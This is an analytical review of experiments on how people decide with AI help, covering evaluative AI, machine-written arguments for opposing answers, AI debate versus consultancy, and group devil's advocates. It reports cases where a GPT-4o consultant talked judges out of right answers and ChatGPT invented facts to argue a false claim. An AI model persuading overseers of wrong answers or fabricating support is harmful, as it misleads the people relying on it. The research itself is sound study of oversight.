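Suppose 20% of the patients at an invented clinic have a certain disease, so that the odds are 1 to 4. One finding occurs in 40% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 4, which adds 2 bits. Another occurs in 30% of patients with the disease and 60% of the others, giving a ratio of 0.5, which subtracts 1 bit. For a patient with both findings:

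log₂ of the odds = −2 + 2 − 1 = −1

The odds are therefore 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and 40% × 30% = 12% of them, or 24 people, show both findings. Of the other 800, 10% × 60% = 6%, or 48 people, show both. So 24 of the 72 patients with both findings have the disease.

The starting odds matter as much as the weights. If only 1% of patients had the disease, findings worth +3 bits would raise its probability to only about 7%. If a display shows only the weights, reviewers have to supply the base rate themselves, and they may forget to.

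Le and colleagues would also let experts multiply each finding's weight by a number for the finding's importance. A dermatologist who saw that a skin-cancer model was counting dense hair as evidence could set the importance of dense hair to zero.

### When the weights do not add up

Multiplying 40% by 30% in the count above assumes that the two findings are independent among patients with the disease, meaning that one finding doesn't make the other more or less likely. Multiplying 10% by 60% assumes the same for patients without the disease. If either assumption is false, the sum can be wrong.

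If the clinic's second finding also has a likelihood ratio of 4 but always occurs together with the first, adding the weights gives −2 + 2 + 2 = +2, or odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 80%. But the correct probability is 50%, because the second finding adds no information once the clinician knows about the first.

Partial overlap causes a smaller error. Suppose that, among patients with the first finding, the second occurs in 90% of those with the disease and 60% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.5 (0.6 bits) instead of 4, and the correct probability is 60%. Correlation can also make the sum too small, for instance when two findings are each fairly common in healthy people, who almost never have both.

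Le and colleagues calculated their weights with Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption is doubtful for house prices, which they studied, because newer houses often have better kitchens and central air conditioning. The bars for age, kitchen quality and air conditioning could all favour a high price partly because the house is new, and a reviewer who counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would be too confident.

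With three or more hypotheses, adding weights of evidence can give the wrong answer even when the findings are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose diagnoses A, B and C are equally likely. One finding occurs in 50% of patients with A, 90% with B and 10% with C, and a second finding occurs in 50% with A, 10% with B and 90% with C. Each finding occurs in 50% of patients with B or C overall, the same as for A, so each has a weight of zero for A. Yet a patient with both findings has a 58% probability of A, up from 33%, because both occur together in 25% of patients with A but only 9% of patients with B or C. Comparing A with B and C separately avoids this problem. Miller allows for such comparisons, but Le and colleagues added up weights that compare each of three price ranges with the other two combined.

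### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people from the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, with six facts about each, and judged how likely the price was to be low, medium or high. The three likelihoods had to add up to 100. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six, and was highly uncertain about three houses in each group.

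Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first saw the AI recommendation and the evidence for and against it. The second saw the same evidence but not the answer it was about. The third could see the evidence for and against each of the three prices, with no recommendation.

| What participants saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
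| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

For the two groups that saw no recommendation, overreliance and underreliance are based on how often their answers matched the AI's hidden answer. Compared with the recommendation group, people with evidence on all three prices agreed with far fewer wrong predictions (p < 0.001) and somewhat fewer right ones (p = 0.001). Each group took about 18 minutes.

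Participants who saw evidence on all three prices were clearly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with right predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points in the recommendation group. That is an increase of 14 points, while the best group in the film-review experiment gained about six. Participants can't have done this simply by doubting uncertain predictions, because the researchers had made uncertainty equally common among right and wrong ones. They probably used their own knowledge of houses to settle close calls. But the experiment included only six wrong predictions, so the result may depend partly on those particular houses.

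The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Somebody who is 80% sure scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. The group with evidence on all three prices had a significantly better score than the recommendation group (p = 0.016). But people can lower this score either by choosing better or by being less sure of bad choices. As published, the formula seems to count only the probability a participant gave to the price they chose. On that reading, a person who gave each price a one-in-three chance and picked at random would average 0.22, better than any of the three groups. The participants were evidently too confident, unsurprisingly, since half the AI's predictions were wrong. Seeing evidence for several prices may have helped mainly by reducing their confidence.

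The number of wrong predictions also favoured the new display. If the display had the same effects with a model that was right on 80 houses out of 100, people would agree with about four fewer wrong predictions and about five fewer right ones. People who reject a wrong prediction can still answer incorrectly, because two other prices remain. At these rates, the new display would reduce the number of correct answers whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

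In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained each choice in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, people with evidence on all three prices cited the evidence more often than the other groups. When two prices had similar support, some people noticed and relied on the facts they considered most important. People who saw evidence for a hidden recommendation often ignored that evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

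Le and colleagues also found what they call deceptive evidence, where the strongest evidence favoured a wrong answer. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everybody chose medium, but the price was high. Withholding the recommendation can't prevent such errors, because the evidence comes from the same model as the recommendation. A second model with different weaknesses has a better chance of revealing them.

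### The income experiment

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, added the groups that the house-price experiment lacked. In October 2024, each of 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about four real people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each of the four earned more than the median income. They received £3, plus up to £6 for good estimates.

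The AI was a logistic regression that was right about 15 of the 20 people used in the experiment. The evidence came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its input features, giving each a positive or negative contribution. Participants saw these contributions as bar charts and as text that GPT-4o wrote from the numbers.

| Group | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Cognitive load (NASA-TLX) |
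|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind buttons) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

Kornowicz predicted that the evaluative AI group would make the best decisions, take longest and report the most mental effort. None of these predictions held. The group had the worst average score, though the differences between the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Participants who received evidence were significantly slower than those with no AI or only a recommendation. Cognitive load, measured with a standard questionnaire on effort and mental demand, did not differ significantly.

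The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because four estimates per person make each score noisy and Kornowicz planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects. But the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −0.01 to +0.07 for the difference between the evaluative AI group and the group without AI, where negative means improvement. A large benefit from this version of evaluative AI is therefore unlikely.

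The button clicks help explain why. Of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group, 57 opened the evidence in every round, and the other 34 skipped at least some of it. Those who looked usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other. They seem to have clicked the buttons to reveal the whole display rather than to test an idea of their own.

Kornowicz also asked participants how they had reached their estimates. In the group without AI, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the people they judged, compared with 55% in the evaluative AI group and between 51% and 66% in the others. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that participants left some of their thinking to the AI, whatever form its help took. But participants with an AI may just have had something else to write about.

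### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differed in almost every part of their design.

| | House prices | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Low, medium, high | Above or below the median |
| Cases per person | 12, after 3 practice cases | 4 |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| AI right on the cases used | 6 of 12 | 15 of 20 |
| Evidence | Weight of evidence, as bars | SHAP values, as bars and text |
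| Evidence visible at the start | For the low price | None in the evaluative AI group |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |
| Group with only a recommendation | No | Yes |
| Bonus | £2 for at least 9 right answers | Up to £6, depending on the Brier score |

The AI's accuracy on the chosen cases is probably the most important difference. Hiding the recommendations protects people from a bad influence when half are wrong, but removes useful advice when three in four are right. The income model's accuracy was almost exactly the break-even rate calculated above, so even the effects found in the house-price experiment would have brought little or no gain with that model.

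Le and colleagues compared evidence on all the answers with a recommendation plus evidence. In the income experiment, a recommendation plus evidence did no better than having no AI, and the recommendation alone produced the best average score. The house-price display may therefore have beaten a weak version of the usual design.

The experiments roughly agree on their most similar comparison. In the income study, the group that saw all the evidence at once without a recommendation scored 0.016 better than the group that also saw a recommendation. The corresponding difference for house prices was 0.023. The income difference could easily be chance, but it gives little reason to think that withholding a recommendation had opposite effects in the two studies. The poor score came from the version with buttons, in which participants saw the evidence only if they chose to.

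Evaluative AI is also a poor fit for questions with only two answers, because any evidence that an income is above the median is evidence that it isn't below, which leaves a participant no other hypothesis to explore. With three possible prices, people could discover that low and medium had similar support. Kornowicz suggests that future tests should use more than two answers, and Le and colleagues expected more interesting results with more than three.

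The income participants also had to read two paragraphs of text as well as the bar charts. Kornowicz had added the text because people in a pretest did not understand the charts well, but some of it was confusing. In a published example about one person, the text lists being divorced as an argument against a high income and being married as an argument for one. This may be a mistake by GPT-4o. Language models can also write full arguments for both sides, which people may find easier to follow than a list of contributions.

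The difference in pay is a less likely explanation, because the income participants earned more for accuracy and should, if anything, have looked at the evidence more carefully. They also knew that their AI was right 77% of the time, whereas the house-price participants did not know how often theirs was right.

Neither experiment tested a shortlist of likely answers on its own, although Miller's proposal includes one. Kornowicz cites work by Cresswell and colleagues (2024) in which such lists improved people's accuracy at classifying images. The lists came from conformal prediction, a method that puts enough answers in each list for a chosen share of the lists to contain the right one.

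### The skin-cancer tool

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, working version of the diagnosis example, a web application called EvaSkan for images of skin lesions. The user uploads an image and selects one of seven diagnoses. The application marks the visual features it has found. For each feature, it shows five other images with that feature and gives the feature's weight of evidence for or against the selected diagnosis.

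One version uses 12 named features, such as irregular streaks or a bluish-white veil, which it learned from a separate set of labelled images. The other finds recurring features without using labels and numbers them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. Unnamed features can include things nobody thought to label, but reviewers have to work out what they are. *Domain 2*, a page of materials for a user study of skin-cancer diagnosis, lists seven features, one of which is hair. A dermatologist can disregard that feature only after recognising it as hair.

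The researchers tested the models on 140 images, 20 for each diagnosis. The best of three image networks had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 80.3 in its original form. The version with eight unnamed features scored 80.6, and the version with named features scored 79.5. Reducing the network to a few visible features therefore barely changed its score. No clinicians took part, so the test did not measure whether they decide better with the tool.

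The training data contained 1,000 images for each diagnosis. The original collection of 10,015 images was much less balanced, so the researchers enlarged the smaller groups. The balanced training makes the weights easier to compare but leaves out how common each disease is, so a clinician has to remember that most moles are harmless.

*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that also lets the reviewer correct the evidence. If the model has misread a lesion's pigment pattern, the clinician changes that entry and the system recalculates the diagnoses, which may add melanoma to the list. This could prevent some errors from deceptive evidence if the model misread the image and the clinician notices. It would not help if the model had read all the features correctly but weighted them badly.

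### Tests with professionals

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured whether evaluative AI itself makes professionals more accurate. The materials in *Domain 2* describe a small comparison in which each participant diagnoses lesions with both a recommendation and a hypothesis-driven display, rates the two and then discusses them in an interview. According to the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, participants using the hypothesis-driven display can rate the likelihood of all seven diagnoses without opening every one. This allows the selective search that Miller wants to prevent, but it is closer to how clinicians would use such a tool.

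The nearest controlled test with professionals withheld the recommendation in some cases, but did not sort the evidence into for and against. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers had limited time, and worked on some cases without AI, some with a display that summarised the patient's information, and some with the same summary plus a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

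Providers made significantly more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than without AI. The summary alone didn't significantly improve decisions, but it also wasn't significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't establish which is better. Neither slowed providers down. The recommendation came at the end, when many providers had already formed a view, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it made them check their decision. It was also the most popular kind of help, although some providers thought it lacked nuance or could bias them. Emergencies are a hard test for evaluative AI because Miller intended it for people with time to explore.

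A dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 gives some further reason to doubt that adding evidence helps. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Similarly, the recommendation-only group had the best average in the income experiment. However, the explanations supported the model's answer, so the study did not test evidence on both sides. It also found that people relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own assessment, which fits Miller's argument for starting with the reviewer's hypothesis.

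Studies of how clinicians work are more encouraging, though they don't measure accuracy. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), some clinicians resisted using AI information at all, but many used it to interpret measurements, judge a patient's overall state, and form and evaluate treatment plans. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a clinical system that marks five-second segments of a recording where it predicts a high risk. Clinicians rewatched those segments as often as they wanted and compared the prediction with what they saw. This let them check the AI's evidence directly, which participants in the house-price and income experiments could not do.

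## Machine-written arguments for the other answer

Reviewers who are given a list of findings still have to build the case against an answer themselves. A large language model can write that case for them in ordinary prose. The designer doesn't need a second model that disagrees, because the same model will argue for either side when told to.

The main risk comes from how easily these arguments can be produced. An argument written on request is no sign that the prediction is wrong, just as disagreement is no sign of a mistake when a model was trained to disagree about that case. Only the argument's content can help the reviewer, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may be as persuasive as one for the right answer.

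### From a pair of prompts to a debate

The simplest version needs only two prompts. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave ChatGPT a claim and ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. They asked it to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false. Readers saw the two explanations side by side and could not reply to either.

Software that plays devil's advocate in a conversation has to keep track of what it should oppose. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a devil's advocate for group chats. One component summarises the majority's opinion, another acknowledges that opinion and then gently questions it, and a third checks that the new message doesn't repeat an old one. The software posts a message after every eight turns,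 enough for each of four people to speak twice.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Both debaters usually run on the same model. Each debater states its case, reads the opponent's and responds, typically over three rounds. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

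### How often wrong arguments persuade

Consultancy experiments can measure how persuasive a wrong argument is, because the researchers choose which answer the AI defends. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each of 448 consultancy sessions, a participant judged whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned GPT-4o while it defended a randomly chosen answer, and then judged the claim again.

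| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant defended | Sessions | Judge's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

The consultant was more persuasive when it was right. When it argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 75% of sessions if that answer was wrong, but still switched in 51% if that answer was right. Among judges whose first answer was right, those with mainstream beliefs switched about 60% of the time and sceptics 39%.

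The style of an argument gave judges little warning that it supported the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues used two language models to classify the consultants' tactics. Presenting conflicting evidence was the most common tactic whether the consultant defended the right answer or the wrong one, and emotional appeals were rare.

At these rates, if a reviewer's first answers were right in 80 of 100 cases, a system that argued against all of them would make the reviewer abandon about 41 right answers and correct about 15 wrong ones. Arguing against every first answer would increase the number of right answers only if fewer than about 60% of the first answers were right. However, the judges in these sessions heard only one side, while most designs for reviewers show both.

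### Explanations for both answers

Si and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection written to fool people, so they were hard to check. The study split the workers into five groups of 16 and gave each group different help. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Discrimination gap |
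|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Verdict with one explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages, verdict and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. For the three groups that never saw a verdict, it measures agreement with a hidden answer.

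Compared with a single explanation, two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the verdict was wrong (p = 0.009), but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right (p = 0.008). People got somewhat better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but because right verdicts were much more common, switching to two-sided explanations would lose about 11 correct answers per 100 claims and gain about 5. At these rates, two-sided explanations would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right less than 60% of the time.

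Two-sided explanations also did not do significantly better than the Wikipedia passages. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for a single explanation. Si and colleagues concluded that adding an explanation to the passages did not help further. But if the two columns are weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, the group that saw both had the highest overall accuracy, about 77% compared with 74% for the passages alone. The differences between these two groups were not significant, but each had only 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

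In 42% of their comments, participants said they had chosen between the explanations by comparing how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given. This failure was a useful clue, but a model that follows instructions better would not provide it.

When ChatGPT did argue for a false claim, it could invent facts to support it. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, when he ranked fifth. The supporting explanation gave his rank as third and the opposing one gave it as fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. A reader who didn't have the passages could not tell which was true.

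The experiment also showed ChatGPT's verdict to people given one explanation but not to people given two. Some of the fall from 87% to 73% may therefore have come from not seeing a verdict that was usually right, rather than from reading an argument against it. No group saw the verdict together with both explanations, which is what a reviewer would usually see.

### Written arguments and the evidence behind them

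To check an argument, a reviewer needs evidence from outside it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied whether people use such evidence when it is easy to reach. Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and certainty score. Some also got a written explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window before deciding whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

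Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and with or without an explanation. Those who had explanations used the documents less often, but still turned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system more used its explanations more and the documents less. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the people most likely to accept a wrong recommendation are also the least likely to check it.

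Placing the documents in the same window may make people more likely to read them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the sources linked in a language model's answer only 22–28% of the time. In their own pilot, people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI again. However, explanations that people call useful don't necessarily make them more accurate. The explanations in this study also did not argue for the opposite answer.

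Looking for evidence can also fail when people begin with the AI's answer. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers read a model's argument for its own answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by the model. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the people who read Wikipedia passages had not seen an AI verdict first, which may be one reason the passages helped them more.

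### Debate compared with consultancy

Debate lets the opposing side answer an argument before the judge decides. Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 debates about the COVID-19 claims. Two GPT-4o debaters cited sources, and the judge could question either in each round. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point difference between the final scores was significant (p < 0.01).

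The published figures imply that judges with mainstream beliefs corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers after a debate and about 42% after a consultancy. They abandoned 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Debate therefore did better in this group almost entirely because judges were argued out of fewer right answers. When these judges stayed wrong, their confidence also rose less after a debate (about 10 points) than after a consultancy (about 20 points).

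For sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups of judges was also uncertain (p = 0.13 in a regression that tested for it).

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Each participant chose between two such statements, read a debate and chose again. Participants judged only one debate each, so earlier debates could not influence their answers.

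Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). When the researchers combined several judges' answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question after a debate did not improve their accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. After the debate, they asked some judges a different question on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). They base the claim on the similarity between this score and the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the debated question. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13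 points, so the experiment can't distinguish full transfer from none.

According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. Reviewers often see the same image or file as the AI and may know more about the case, so debate may help them less than it helped people judging unfamiliar claims.

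### What judges believe before they start

Starting beliefs can make a useless procedure look helpful or harmful. If a procedure made a random 30% of people switch answers, a group that started with 41% right answers would finish with about 46%, and a group that started with 85% would finish with 64%. A group that started near 50% would barely change. An experimenter who compared only the scores before and after would report a gain in the first group and a loss in the second.

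Carro and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by recruiting roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each general topic. That let them count changes in both directions, but it did not equalise accuracy on the specific questions. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and nine points below chance. If its members had chosen again at random, their accuracy would have risen nine points to 50%, more than half of the reported gain.

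After the debate, 53 of 92 judges answered correctly. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. After consultancy, 39 of 80 judges answered correctly. The difference is nine percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that debate improved on these judges' initial beliefs, but only weak evidence that it left people more accurate than consultancy did.

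People who start with more right answers have more of them to lose. At the rates for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment, debate would help only if fewer than about 76% of first answers were right. Specialists might be harder to mislead than those judges, which would raise the threshold. The tests with AI judges show that starting accuracy alone doesn't determine whether debate helps. Without any instruction about what to believe, both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 began with about 85% right answers. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and GPT-5.2 rose to 90% (p = 0.044).

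When several AI judges discussed a question, wrong views could spread more easily than right ones. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and put them in panels of three. Outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges with false beliefs adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, right views spread more easily than wrong ones.

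Judges' own knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

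### When the judge can learn the AI's own answer

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have recommended, but a reviewer does. The recommendation gives the reviewer a belief to confirm, but it is also useful information if the AI is usually right. Ordinary consultancy removes that information because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, so a reviewer who always accepted the consultant's answer would do no better than chance.

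A fairer comparison for debate is open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it would have given anyway. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weaker language models as judges and found that debate had no consistent overall advantage. Debate did better when the stronger model's own answer was wrong and worse when that answer was right, much like the two-sided explanations.

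The first study by Recchia and colleagues put people in a similar position. Its 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After a first guess, they questioned an OpenAI model from 2023 and could ask it for the answer directly. They knew it was right most of the time, and its answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers.

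| | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Shift toward the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The arguments made people move less toward the model's answer. After an average shift, someone who began undecided would be about 74% sure of that answer with the arguments and 83% sure without them. But in the planned test, the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved (p = 0.43). Someone who accepted all the model's answers would have scored 75%, at least as well as people did with or without the arguments.

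Participants who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions it got right. This analysis was exploratory, though. In their planned test of discrimination, the researchers measured whether the arguments widened the gap between people's shifts toward right answers and their shifts toward wrong ones, and found no significant effect (p = 0.48).

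These results are compatible. People in both groups moved further toward right answers (1.51 on average) than toward wrong ones (0.80). If the arguments reduced both shifts by a similar amount, they could have kept some people from accepting a wrong answer while leaving most people convinced by the right ones. That would improve accuracy on the model's errors without making anyone better at recognising a bad argument.

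People who had read both arguments were less sure of the model's answers. Since those answers were right three times in four, the readers' stated probabilities were less accurate, which worsened the Brier score but doesn't show in the accuracy figures. A doctor who uses such a probability to decide whether to order another test could be worse off even if the yes-or-no answer stays the same.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model supported the right answer once the participant questioned it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions worked with a model from 2023, but it would help less against a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

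### Devil's advocates for individuals and groups

A conversational devil's advocate can respond to the reviewer's reasons, unlike a fixed pair of explanations, but the results for reliance are similar. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended answers with one that provided analysis and one that acted as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The AI that provided analysis reduced both when it performed badly. Evaluative AI, which also supplies evidence without a recommendation, likewise looked best in an experiment where the model was often wrong.

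A group may settle on the AI recommendation before anyone has questioned it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a language model as the dissenter in teams that predicted risks. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, write that the model's challenges improved decisions under the right conditions and led teams to examine the information more carefully without disrupting the discussion.

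Lee and colleagues studied whether dissent from an AI helps the person with the least power in a group. They formed 24 groups of four in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the junior that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay. The groups chose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with a devil's advocate based on GPT-4o. In half of the groups, the devil's advocate could also pass on the junior's private messages as if they were its own.

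| Juniors' average ratings, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Psychological safety | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Juniors liked the discussion more when the AI raised its own objections. When it passed on the juniors' objections instead, they felt less safe and more marginalised, although the feature was meant to protect them. Several had expected their views to be taken more seriously if they came from the AI, but the seniors dismissed them. One senior admitted to ignoring the messages because they came from a machine. If a hospital used software to pass on a nurse's doubts anonymously, colleagues might likewise take them less seriously because they seemed to come from a machine.

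The groups' final choices matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether dissent improved the decisions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar reactions to a devil's advocate. One junior felt less alone in disagreeing, while another thought the effort was pointless if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

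Design work also has no single correct answer, but researchers can observe whether objections change what people produce. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reflected on its own work. A second followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the site would affect. A third received two rounds of objections that an AI agent wrote from the point of view of people such as city staff or older residents.

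Students who used the agent edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 0.5 for those who only reflected. One student in the agent group had proposed a chatbot that would answer every question online. The agent generated the objection that some older people don't use computers or smartphones, so the student changed the chatbot to pass callers on to the city's call centre.

Students who followed the written steps edited 1.6 ideas, not significantly fewer than those with the agent, and both groups reported the same amount of reconsideration. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a specific prompt to consider objections, as in the 1984 consider-the-opposite experiments, and a printed list of questions could provide some of it at little cost. The agent had the advantage of raising objections to the student's own draft. Students with only the written steps added fewer new ideas than those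 who simply reflected, and some said thinking about conflicts in general made them doubt all their ideas.

Of the 125 labels the students attached to the agent's objections, 50% were "useful" and 26% "not useful". But the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they had met the design goal, and the experiment did not measure whether the edits improved the designs. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had survived the agent's objections. Han and Martelaro warn against this confidence, because a model's made-up objection isn't evidence of how common or important the concern is among real residents.

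## Sending disagreements between reviewer and AI to another person

In the designs described so far, one reviewer weighs the contrary evidence and decides. The reviewer can instead judge the case first, without seeing the AI's answer. If the two answers match, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person judges the case and makes the final decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this a hybrid confirmation tree. Its trigger, the rule for choosing which cases need contrary evidence, is disagreement between the reviewer and the AI. The system doesn't have to predict which expert would dissent, and nobody has to read a machine-written objection.

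Some hospitals already work in a similar way without AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently. In the hybrid procedure, the AI does one of those first two readings.

### The accuracy formula

Let p_H be the probability that a person is right and p_AI the probability that the AI is right. The formula assumes that each case has two possible answers, that both people are equally accurate, and that all three judges make their errors independently. The final answer is then right in three situations:

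- The first person and the AI are both right: p_H·p_AI
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: p_H(1−p_AI)p_H
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1−p_H)p_AI·p_H

Adding these gives the accuracy of the whole procedure:

accuracy = p_H·p_AI + p_H(1−p_AI)p_H + (1−p_H)p_AI·p_H

The table works through two cases in which people are right 70% of the time.

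| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI right | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| First person right, AI wrong, second person right | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| First person wrong, AI right, second person right | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Final accuracy | 82.6% | 88.9% |
| Cases that need a second person | 38% | 32% |

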